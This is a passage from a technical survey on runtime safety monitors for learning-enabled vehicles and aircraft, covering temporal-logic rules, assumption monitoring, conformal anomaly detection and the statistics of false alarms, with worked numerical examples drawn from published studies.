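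(−10° ≤ he ≤ 10°) ∨ ¬H[2 s](he < −10° ∨ he > 10°)

Here *he* is the heading error, ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and H[2 s] means "at every reading in the past 2 seconds". The formula means that the heading error must be within 10° now or have been within 10° at some reading in the past 2 seconds. With one reading per second, the monitor raises an alarm when three readings in a row are out of range.

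| Time (s) | Heading error | Last three readings all out of range? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6° | No | Pass |
| 1 | 11° | No | Pass |
| 2 | 9° | No | Pass |
| 3 | 12° | No | Pass |
| 4 | 13° | No | Pass |
| 5 | 14° | Yes | Alarm |
| 6 | 12° | Yes | Alarm |
| 7 | 7° | No | Pass |

The tolerance prevents a false alarm at 1 second but delays the real one. The aircraft may taxi at up to 5 m/s, so between the reading at 3 seconds and the alarm at 5 seconds it can travel 10 m and drift about 2.2 m sideways. Another of He and Schumann's rules lets the aircraft point towards the right-hand edge of the runway for up to 10 seconds when it is already near that edge. Even at a heading error of 5°, it could drift more than 4 m in that time, so the distance that counts as "near" must be at least that large. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and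 other physical AI systems, recommends that engineers specify a threshold, a response and a deadline for every monitored condition.

A small mistake in a formula can change what a monitor checks. Another rule from He and colleagues should raise an alarm when a large heading error lasts about 10 seconds. As printed, it requires the error to stay above 10° until it falls to 8° or less. An aircraft whose error goes from 12° to 9° to 7° is turning back correctly, but the 9° reading meets neither condition and sets off the alarm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes having large general-purpose AI models draft rules from requirements and verification results. This could save work, but engineers would still need to test each rule on short data streams to catch such mistakes.

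### Setting the limits

He and Schumann set many of their limits by statistical analysis of simulated taxi runs. Their software varies conditions such as starting position, heading and time of day, and fits a statistical model to the results. Each run takes about three minutes, so the software then chooses further runs near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, where they are most informative.

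The clock rule came from this analysis. The network had been trained only on images taken at 9 a.m., and it performed badly in the afternoon, when the aircraft's own shadow appeared on the runway. The rule allows taxiing until 14:30, but He and Schumann report that performance drops after 14:00, and the 2022 paper reports satisfactory performance only until about 13:00. The time of day is also only a proxy for the light. Shadows are longer in December than in June, and a storm can darken the runway at noon. Passing this check therefore doesn't show that the images resemble those on which the network performed well.

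Dirt on the lens needs a more detailed rule. In much of the image a dark spot made little difference, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could make the system fail. The monitor therefore compares the position of any spot with a map of the risky areas. Reacting to every spot above a certain size would cause many false alarms.

Repeated statistical checks also cause false alarms. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a monitor applies it to 20 independent sets of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) addresses this problem for barrier certificates, mathematical functions used to show that a system stays out of unsafe states. Such a certificate is valid only if its expected value changes within certain limits from one step to the next. The monitor accumulates evidence that this condition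 has failed and raises an alarm when the evidence crosses a boundary adapted to the planned length of the mission.

Anytime-valid methods typically keep a positive score that starts at 1 and does not rise on average while the condition holds. If the condition always holds, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the monitor checks it.

### From assumptions to a guarantee

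A passed check is more useful if engineers know what follows from it. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, define an assumption as a testable condition that lets engineers transfer a guarantee from a model to the real system:

(the guarantee holds for the model) ∧ (the assumption holds) ⇒ (the guarantee holds in operation)

One review collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. More than half of the labels given to these assumptions concerned modelling, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Many published guarantees therefore probably depend on accurate sensing without saying so, and engineers have no written condition to monitor.

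Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, show how to connect several assumptions to one guarantee. In their example, an underwater vehicle uses sonar to follow a pipeline and avoid obstacles. Engineers use a mathematical model to prove that the vehicle neither loses the pipeline nor hits an obstacle, under assumptions that include these six:

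- A1: the vehicle is in a state that the proof covers.
- A2: it moves as the model predicts.
- A3: the error in its measured distance to an obstacle is within a limit.
- A4: the errors in its measured distance and heading to the pipeline are within limits.
- A5: it does not miss any obstacle.
- A6: it does not report an obstacle that is not there.

Some of these assumptions matter only at certain times. While the vehicle reports an obstacle, A5 is irrelevant. While it reports none, A3 and A6 are irrelevant. If D means "the vehicle currently reports an obstacle", the proof applies when

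A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ [(¬D ∧ A5) ∨ (D ∧ A3 ∧ A6)]

The paper's formula swaps A5 and A6, contradicting the explanation beside it. A monitor built from this formula would ignore missed obstacles whenever the vehicle reported a clear path.

The proof guarantees safety if the whole condition holds, so the probability that the condition holds is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe. The vehicle may still be safe when an assumption fails, for example because a current pushes it away from an obstacle. A low probability that the condition holds means that the proof may no longer apply, not that a collision is likely.

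This logic connects monitoring directly to a proof made before release. Abeywickrama and colleagues find that runtime assurance methods generally lack a strong connection of this kind.

### Combining two confidences

The underwater vehicle cannot observe its true distance from the pipeline, so a monitor can give only a probability that an assumption holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) develops a method for combining such probabilities. The method first calibrates each monitor, adjusting its output so that, for example, the assumption holds about 80% of the time when the monitor outputs 0.8.

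Suppose one monitor gives a probability of 0.9 that the vehicle is in a state the proof covers, and another gives 0.8 that it moves and senses as the model predicts. If the proof needs both assumptions and they are independent, the combined confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Ruchkin and colleagues also test a weighted average, which with equal weights would give 0.85. This is too high, because the probability that both assumptions hold cannot exceed 0.8, the probability of the less likely one.

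Their proven lower bound on the probability that both assumptions hold is much lower than the product of the two monitors' outputs. If the product is *x* and each monitor's calibration error is at most *e*, the bound is (x − e)². With *x* = 0.72 and *e* = 0.05, the bound is only 0.45. It is low partly because it uses only the product and not the two separate outputs.

Multiplying probabilities can also give the wrong result when the assumptions depend on each other. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the chance that both hold is between 0.7 and 0.8 however they depend on each other, so the product, 0.72, is close. The estimated chance of failure can be much further off when safety requires only one of two assumptions to hold, such as at least one of two sonars working. If the sonars fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. If murky water disables both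 at once, that chance may be only 0.9, which makes losing both sonars five times as likely.

Dependence between the monitors causes a different error. Suppose the water is murky in a fifth of the moments when the state monitor outputs 0.9. The vehicle is in a covered state in 60% of those murky moments and in 97.5% of the clear ones. That averages to 90%, so the monitor is calibrated at this output. But if the model monitor outputs 0.5 in murky water, multiplying the outputs gives 0.45, while the true chance could be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

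The paper's proofs rule this case out by assuming that the combined confidence adds no information about an assumption beyond what that assumption's monitor provides. Ruchkin and colleagues add that treating the assumptions as independent is conservative unless their violations share a cause. The examples show that a shared cause can make the result too high or too low, depending on the logical formula and on how the monitors react. The position paper on the pipeline vehicle recommends modelling all the assumptions about one component together, because they are almost always correlated.

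The researchers tested the method in simulation on an underpowered car that had to reach a hilltop within 110 time steps and an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline, sometimes with a stuck fin. The scores below give the chance that a monitor assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

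| | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 2,002 | 194 |
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The product clearly helped for the car but hardly improved on the better single monitor for the underwater vehicle. It could also be overconfident, exceeding the actual share of safe outcomes by about 18 percentage points in the worst range of outputs on both systems. More cautious calibration removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but not for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning rather than as a final judgement on safety.

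### Looking two seconds ahead

Asaadi and colleagues estimate the probability that a property holds without first proving a guarantee. They call this probability an assurance measure. For a taxiing aircraft that also uses a camera and a neural network, it is

Pr(|CTE| < 2 m)

where CTE is the true cross-track error. To calculate it, they use a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a model of how the probabilities of linked variables change over time. The model divides the runway into nine strips, seven of which lie within 2 m of the centreline. It then combines the latest image, the neural network's earlier estimates, the aircraft's probable previous position and a check for unusual images into a probability for each strip. The assurance measure is the sum for the seven inner strips.

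The model forecasts about two seconds ahead by repeating the calculation for six steps of 0.33 seconds without new observations. Asaadi and colleagues based this period on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after exceeding the 2 m limit. They reject the claim when the probability of being at least 2 m from the centreline reaches 30%, a threshold meant to balance safety against needless stops. Software then commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop.

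Asaadi and colleagues built the model from about 37,000 flight-simulator images and tested it under other simulated conditions. In overcast weather at 12:15, the assurance measure identified 99% of the cases in which the aircraft was beyond the limit, compared with 1% for the neural network's position estimates. But the measure also rejected the claim in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit. In clear weather at 11:45, it identified 80% of the violations, compared with 20% for the network's estimates. It made no errors in three other tests, but the paper does not report how many violations those tests contained, so the perfect scores are hard to interpret.

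The 30% threshold may fail on inputs unlike those used to build the model. According to the paper, such inputs lead the model to spread probability evenly over the possible positions. If each of the nine strips gets the same probability, the two outer strips together get 2/9, or 22%. This is below the threshold, so the claim would stand even though the model's output gives almost no information about where the aircraft is. Engineers could fix this by treating a nearly even distribution as a separate reason for an alarm.

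### Estimating a collision rate

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often harm will occur in the current conditions. It uses a bow-tie diagram, which shows threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle and the resulting harm on the right. Barriers between these events are measures that can stop one event from leading to the next.

In their main example, a self-driving car meets pedestrians and other vehicles. Its camera-based controller is the barrier that should keep it from approaching them too fast. If the controller fails, radar-based emergency braking is the remaining barrier before a collision. The estimated collision rate is

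R = [R₁(1 − b₁) + R₂(1 − b₂)] × (1 − b₃)

where R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the car meets pedestrians and vehicles, b₁ and b₂ are the probabilities that the controller handles them safely, and b₃ is the probability that emergency braking works.

Suppose the car meets one pedestrian and one vehicle per minute, the controller handles 70% of each, and emergency braking prevents 80% of the remaining collisions (b₃ = 0.8). The collision rate is (0.3 + 0.3) × 0.2 = 0.12 per minute, which gives an 11% chance of at least one collision in the next minute. If the radar fails, b₃ drops to zero, the rate rises to 0.6 per minute, and the chance rises to 45%.

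Hartsell and colleagues estimate each barrier's probability of success from simulations. If a condition such as a blurred camera occurs in *n* scenes and the barrier fails in *k* of them, the estimate is 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.62 for 15 failures in 40 scenes. During a trip, software selects the probabilities that match the current weather, faults and monitor outputs. The method avoids simulating every combination of conditions by combining their separate effects, assuming the conditions are independent given whether the barrier succeeded.

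The paper compares the estimates with the outcomes of 608 simulated scenes, which averaged 0.829 collisions per minute. The changing estimates predicted the collisions much better than a constant rate of 0.829 did, improving the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from −740.7 to −709.8. This difference of 30.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e^30.9, or about 26 trillion, although the paper calls 30.9 itself the likelihood ratio. The method tended to overestimate the risk when its estimate was above one collision per minute.

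These collision rates are far higher than those of real cars. Britain averages one collision per 3.85 million km, which at 50 km/h is about one every 4.6 million minutes. The experiment therefore shows that the method can distinguish degrees of very dangerous driving, but not that it is accurate for a car safe enough to release. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random simulation rarely produces the unusual combinations that cause accidents in mature systems, and propose searching for them deliberately.

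The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs are much slower. Adding them increased the car's processing time from 24 to 217 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.7 m in the added time.

The method also assumes that barriers do not share causes of failure. In the example, the controller fails 30% of the time and the brakes 20%, so both fail 6% of the time if they are independent. If every brake failure coincides with a controller failure, both fail 20% of the time, and the true collision rate is more than three times the estimate. Designers can correct this by including the shared cause, such as heavy rain, in the calculation, but only if they have identified it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power.

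### Shared sensors and models

These monitors all depend at least partly on the sensors or models they are meant to check. He and Schumann note that none of their signals contains ground truth. In the heading example, if a knock twisted the camera so that every estimated heading error was 6° too low, the readings of 12°, 13° and 14° would become 6°, 7° and 8°, and the monitor would raise no alarm.

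The other methods have similar weaknesses. Asaadi and colleagues' model uses the same camera images as the neural network, and they built it from the same simulated environments. Hartsell and colleagues assume that the car has exact information about the weather. The underwater vehicle's monitors estimate its position from the same measurements that its controller uses.

The monitor in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) receives only images, but the safety rules it checks concern distances, speeds and clearances. It estimates these quantities from the images and accounts for the uncertainty of the estimates in its result. The estimation happens before a rule is applied, so operators can change the rule without retraining the monitor. An allowance for prediction error probably covers ordinary inaccuracy, but it may be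 too small if the camera has moved since engineers measured that error.

A shared sensor also limits what an operator can conclude from silence. In the earlier example, silence from a monitor that exposes 80% of violations cut the chance that an assumption is false from 10% to about 2%. If half of all violations come from camera faults that also hide them from the monitor, the monitor exposes only 40%, and the chance drops to about 6%. Even if the monitor caught every other violation, the chance would stay above about 5% however long the silence lasted. Reducing it further requires evidence that does not depend on the camera, such as a comparison of the aircraft's estimated position with satellite navigation. He and Schumann include such a signal in their monitor, but they treat its measurements as unverified.

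## Monitors for unforeseen conditions

No one can set a limit for an unforeseen condition, so the monitors that Schleiß and colleagues propose for such conditions have to detect problems from indirect signs, without a description of the cause.

### Indirect signs

One sign of unforeseen conditions is an out-of-distribution input, which is unlike the data used to train or test a model. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate changes in appearance, such as fog or camera noise, from changes in content, such as a new type of object. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* treats detecting such inputs as a check on the closed-world assumption that the system will encounter in operation only the kinds of input that were present in training.

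Disagreement between perception systems is another sign of unforeseen conditions. If a camera system detects an empty lane and a radar detects an object there, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the object is. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both systems can fail for the same reason, as two sonars can in murky water. If two systems each fail in 1 of 10,000 scenes, and half of each one's failures happen in the same scenes, both fail in 1 of 20,000, which is 5,000 times as often as if the failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that no feasible amount of testing can confirm independence.

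Outputs can also be physically implausible. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's software classified the person as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. The label alternated between "other" and "vehicle" until 2.7 seconds before impact, then changed to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. The software never established a path for the person.

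Real objects do not change type several times in three seconds. A monitor that raised an alarm at the third change would have warned at least 2.7 seconds before impact, without any rule about people walking bicycles. However, a limit of three changes is easy to choose in hindsight, and the case doesn't show how often labels change this often in harmless traffic. Other plausibility checks look for bounding boxes of impossible size or shape, or for objects that appear and vanish between frames.

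The remaining sign is an event that a model treated as very improbable. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a perception system that predicts its next sensor readings and treats a large prediction error as a surprise. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears, for example, the system could infer that an undetected vehicle is hiding it. But a system that cannot detect white trucks against clouds would neither predict nor detect one, so its prediction error would stay small until the collision.

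Engineers can apply the same idea to a whole fleet. If the safety case implies one incident of a given type per 100 million km, the chance of two or more in the first 10 million km is about 0.5%. Two incidents that early would be good evidence of an error in the safety case, even if nobody had yet found it. Incident counts are a lagging indicator, so this evidence often comes late.

### Conformal anomaly detection

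Conformal anomaly detection turns "this input looks unusual" into a number with a known false-alarm rate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes such methods as statistical wrappers, because they work with almost any way of scoring how unusual an input is. The usual version has five steps:

1. Engineers collect normal data and divide it into a training set and a calibration set.
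2. They use only the training set to build a scoring function that gives unusual inputs higher scores.
3. They score the *n* calibration examples and store the results.
4. During operation, software scores each new input and counts how many calibration scores are at least as high.
5. It calculates a p-value and raises an alarm if the value is at or below a chosen level α.

The p-value is

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

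If 4 of the 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p = (4 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) = 0.005. The software would raise an alarm at α = 0.05 or 0.01, but not at 0.001.

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) tried two scoring functions for camera images. One uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs familiar images well, so a large error suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The other uses a network trained to map normal images close to a fixed point, and the score is the distance from that point.

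A normal input has at most a probability α of setting off an alarm. This guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 in 1,000 chance of being in the top five.

The added ones in the formula count the new input itself. Cai and Koutsoukos leave them out, which makes almost no difference with their 2,040 calibration images but matters when there are few. With only 19 calibration scores, a normal input would score higher than all of them 1 time in 20. Without the added ones, its p-value would then be 0, so a detector with a 1% threshold would give false alarms 5% of the time. With them, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, so the same detector could never raise an alarm.

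The guarantee does not cover missed detections. A scoring function that returned random numbers would satisfy it, but at α = 0.05 would flag only 5% of novel inputs, the same rate as for normal ones. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) therefore distinguishes the validity of the p-values from the detector's power to find anomalies, which depends on the scoring function.

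The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, but a vehicle fleet uses only one. With 999 independent calibration scores and α = 0.05, the false-alarm rate for a particular set will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. With 99 scores, it could range from under 2% to about 10%. Engineers can correct the p-values to allow for an unlucky set, but the monitor will then miss more anomalies.

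Driving data also fit the exchangeability assumption poorly. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, and winter frames differ from a calibration set collected in summer, so ordinary winter driving could cause far more false alarms than α allows. Engineers can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble current conditions. But as Hennhöfer and colleagues note, weighting can't correct for conditions that are absent from the calibration data, and unforeseen conditions are usually absent.

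### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector that meets its guarantee can produce mostly false alarms, because novel inputs are rare. Suppose one frame in 100,000 is truly novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel frames with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 10 million frames, the results would be:

| | Novel frames | Normal frames |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 499,995 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,499,905 |

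Only 95 of 500,090 alarms are real, or about 0.02%. A camera that takes 20 frames a second would set off a false alarm about once a second, so a car that braked for every alarm would be unusable.

If a check really does detect 95% of novel frames, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance that a frame is novel from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1.9 million. Engineers cannot measure that detection rate for conditions that nobody foresaw, because they have no sample of them.

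A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires much more calibration data. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 105,000. With n calibration scores, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1 ÷ (n + 1), so engineers would need more than 105,000 of them. The detector would probably also miss many more novel frames at that threshold.

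The same shortage of data limits procedures that control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Hennhöfer and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values in a batch and compares each with a limit that depends on its rank. At a target rate of 10%, flagging a single frame in a batch of 100,000 requires a p-value of at most 1 in a million, and so about a million calibration scores.

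### Pooling evidence over time

A detector can do much better by combining frames, because many novel conditions last for seconds or minutes while chance false alarms come and go. One method keeps a running score *M*, which starts at 1 and changes with each new p-value:

M (new) = M (old) × 0.5 ÷ √p

The score rises when p is below 0.25 and falls when p is above 0.25. For independent normal data, the multiplier averages at most 1. The score is therefore anytime-valid, like those used for barrier certificates, and on such data it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

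A frame with p = 0.005 multiplies the score by about 7. At 20 frames a second, three such frames in a row raise the score from 1 to about 354 in 0.15 seconds, past a threshold of 100. In a long normal period, however, the score typically shrinks by about 18% a frame. After one minute it would be around 10⁻¹⁰¹, and it would take six seconds of equally unusual frames to raise it to 100. Designers therefore restart the score regularly or calculate it over a short sliding window.

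The effect on the base rates can be large. Suppose the 100 novel frames in 10 million form a single five-second episode, and each has a p-value of 0.005. The detector restarts every 10 seconds, which gives 50,000 periods, and raises an alarm when the score reaches 10,000. Each normal period has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, so the expected number of false alarms is no more than five. If the detector also detects the novel episode, about one alarm in six is real, compared with one in 5,000 when it judged every frame separately.

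The drawback is a delay in detection. The score reaches 10,000 after five novel frames if the episode begins just after a restart, but it may take about 23 frames if the score has had time to shrink. A car at 50 km/h travels 16 m in those 23 frames. The detector would also miss an unfamiliar object that was in view for only three frames.

These figures assume that normal frames are independent, but similar frames can repeat the same false evidence. If the first five frames after a restart are almost identical, there is a 0.5% chance that all five have a p-value of 0.005 or less, which is enough to raise an alarm. That is 50 times the calculated limit for the whole 10 seconds. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that consecutive camera images are not independent, and use a short window for one of their detectors to limit the problem. They also show a harmless speed-limit sign that the autoencoder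 reconstructed badly, which raised the score until the car had passed the sign.

In their experiment, a simulated car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h had to stop behind another vehicle. A neural network estimated the distance from camera images. Its training data covered rain from 0 to 20 on the simulator's 100-point scale, so anything above 20 counted as novel. In one run with novel rain levels, the estimated distance was wrong by almost 11 m and the car crashed.

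Depending on their settings, the detectors raised false alarms in 0 to 2 of 108 normal runs, and they detected all 92 novel ones. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1 second, in which a car at 90 km/h travels 15 to 26 m. This is a good result for a gradual change in rain but weaker evidence about everyday driving, because the 108 normal runs lasted less than 13 minutes in total, at about seven seconds each. Even no false alarms in that time would be compatible with a rate of 14 an hour.

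### Novelty and error

Operators want to know whether the model is wrong, and an unusual input is only a rough sign of that. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, point out that a model can handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones. In one example, an image classifier was right 94% of the time on ordinary test images and 80% of the time after the researchers made the images much brighter. A detector that rejected all the bright images would discard four correct answers for every mistake it prevented.

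To test the limits of novelty detection, researchers simulated a perfect detector, which flagged every novel image and no others. They combined three sets of ordinary images with various novel ones and tested two neural networks. Even when the novel images showed types of object the network had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the 18 experiments. It usually did worse when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to mislead the network.

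In operation, a perfect novelty detector would probably catch a much smaller share of errors. If a model makes mistakes on 1% of normal frames, it makes about 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 frames, and the single novel frame can add only one more. The detector would therefore catch at most 0.1% of all errors, though that one could matter more than most if mistakes on familiar objects disappear in the next frame.

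A novel input does not always lead to harm. Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their method on simulated roads with painted black lines meant to mislead a self-driving controller. The method detected the lines in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. To estimate the collision rate, Hartsell and colleagues instead use such a detector's output to adjust the controller's estimated chance of success.

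Lin and Dutta (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, describe a monitor that forecasts the vehicle's path, checks whether it would violate a safety rule, and keeps learning as new data arrive. They tested it on collisions between a small F1Tenth car and fixed obstacles, and between a race car and several moving ones. It detected a high share of violations in good time while limiting the loss of precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The monitor can warn of a collision without identifying what is unusual, but someone must first write the rule it checks, and a rule about collisions would not cover a car that blocks an ambulance.

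### A test on runway images

A 2026 aviation experiment by Dario and colleagues illustrates these limits. They trained a small neural network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways to find the runway in images taken during landing. When they tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, it made an error on 20.2% of them, under a strict rule for how closely the box it drew had to match the runway.

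They then added three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the operational design domain. The second compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with those of the training images. The third, an internal monitor, compared values from the network's last layer with those from correct detections in training. The figures are percentages of all test images.

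| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Design domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, only slightly below its 20.2% error rate without any monitor. The internal monitor alone rejected only 11% of images, and the error rate on those it accepted was 18.1%. The check on image properties did little better than chance. The network was wrong on 21.5% of the images it rejected, compared with about 20.2% expected from random rejection.

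The check on image properties was much more useful when the researchers damaged the images. With the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images and the check rejected every one. The internal monitor caught errors on fewer than 5% of the images, perhaps because the noise also distorted the internal values it depends on. The check on image properties also missed most errors with a medium level of frosted-glass blur, where the network was wrong on 38.6% of images and the check caught errors on only 6%.

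Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in a safety-critical system. In the experiment, the monitors judged each image separately, so a monitor that combined evidence from a whole approach might do better. A developer would have to show this on sequences of images, because a network that gets a runway wrong in one frame may well get it wrong in the frames that follow. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a driving monitor by the same trade-off between added safety and lost availability.

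*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific internal check. Researchers first identify the internal features a network relies on to estimate position. If an image does not activate those features, the system discards the estimate. The check is meant to catch images that look normal and produce a confident estimate even though those features are inactive. It would not help if the features were active but misleading, as might happen if a taxiway looked like a runway.

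### What no detector can learn in general

Better engineering could improve these results, but there is a theoretical limit. Fang, Li and colleagues ask in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) whether an algorithm that learns only from normal data can reliably detect whatever novel data arrive later. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that no algorithm can do so in general. If normal and novel data overlap, some inputs could belong to either, and an algorithm cannot learn from normal examples alone how to separate the two.

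Detection can be impossible even when normal and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that this remains true even if there is no limit on how many normal examples the algorithm may collect before it stops. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps. If every training image of a pedestrian shows someone under 1.9 m or over 2 m tall, it is impossible to tell from the data whether a person of 1.95 m is a normal case missing from the training set or something new.

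Further assumptions make detection learnable. If engineers know that every novel input is more than some distance τ from every normal one, they can accept anything within τ of a normal example and flag the rest. The detector then never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as engineers collect more normal examples. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove positive results for data whose probability varies smoothly, provided that normal and novel data do not overlap.

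These theorems are compatible with the conformal guarantee because the guarantee limits only false alarms, while learnability requires the detector to keep both false alarms and missed detections close to the lowest achievable level. The theorems also do not show that detectors fail in practice. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when novel images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style, and they advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

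The claim "the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs" in a safety case therefore depends on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones. Assuming a distance of τ between images is hard to justify on a street, where a few pixels may separate a plastic bag from a small animal. The assumption is also hard to test, because engineers would need examples of the conditions they did not foresee.

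### Finding unknown unknowns, or renaming them

A novelty detector can detect unknown unknowns, even though the engineers who install it have already foreseen that unfamiliar inputs might arrive. Unfamiliar inputs are a known unknown as a general category, but a particular input can still be an unknown unknown. A designer can expect something unfamiliar to appear on the road without having any idea that it will be an electric unicycle. The designer still has no model of a unicycle, no estimate of how often one appears and no test of how the car reacts to it.

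An alarm indicates an unexpected input, disagreement or outcome, but it does not identify the cause, which may be a unicycle, a dirty lens or chance. The condition becomes a known unknown when a person examines the recording, identifies the unicycle and adds it to the list of conditions to test. Schleiß and colleagues write that a system should identify its *exposure* to an unknown hazardous condition, which is more accurate than saying that it identifies the condition. But "hazardous" is too strong for a novelty detector, because the alarm alone does not establish danger.

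The monitor is useful before anyone has identified the cause of a warning, since a car can slow down for an object it cannot classify. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that this benefit depends on other parts of the system acting on the warning. If the planning software ignores it, the car is no safer, although engineers may still learn from the recording.

Some unknown unknowns produce no signal that these monitors could detect. In the earlier examples, a novelty detector could miss the unicycle rider and the combination of low sun and a wet road, and it could not reveal wrong labels in the test set.

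Engineers therefore cannot infer from a month without alarms that few unknown unknowns remain. They can estimate a monitor's detection rate by, for example, leaving electric scooters out of the training data and counting how many the monitor flags. This test would provide good evidence about scooters and perhaps similar vehicles, but such tests cover only the kinds of surprise that someone thought to include.

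## Updating confidence in a safety claim from field data

Field data should change how strongly engineers believe the claims in a safety case. Some researchers calculate this change with subjective logic, a probability calculus that keeps a separate figure for missing evidence. Jøsang built it on Dempster–Shafer theory in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*.

### Opinions built from counts

In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d*, uncertainty *u* and a base rate *a*. The first three add up to 1. The base rate is the probability that people would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5. Laxman and colleagues took belief and disbelief from experts' answers, but engineers can also calculate them from *r* successes and *s* failures:

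b = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

d = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The 2 is the usual weight for prior knowledge, and a larger weight would make uncertainty fall more slowly. The expected probability of success is b + a × u, where a is the base rate. When a is 0.5, this equals (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2), which is the same as adding one success and one failure to the observed counts.

With no observations, uncertainty is 1 and the expected probability is 0.5. After 500 successes and 500 failures, the expected probability is still 0.5, but uncertainty has dropped to 0.002. A single probability would hide this difference between complete ignorance and evenly split evidence, which *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) calls fundamental.

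Every opinion of this kind corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is. Its two parameters are r + 2a and s + 2(1 − a). After 5 successes and 5 failures, 95% of the area under the curve lies between success rates of 23% and 77%. After 500 of each, it lies between 47% and 53%.

### The traffic-cone detector

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* applies these formulas to its detector of traffic cones, which found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106:

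b = 2,334 ÷ 2,442 ≈ 0.956

d = 106 ÷ 2,442 ≈ 0.043

u = 2 ÷ 2,442 ≈ 0.001

The matching Beta distribution puts the detector's recall, the share of cones it finds, between 94.8% and 96.4% with 95% probability.

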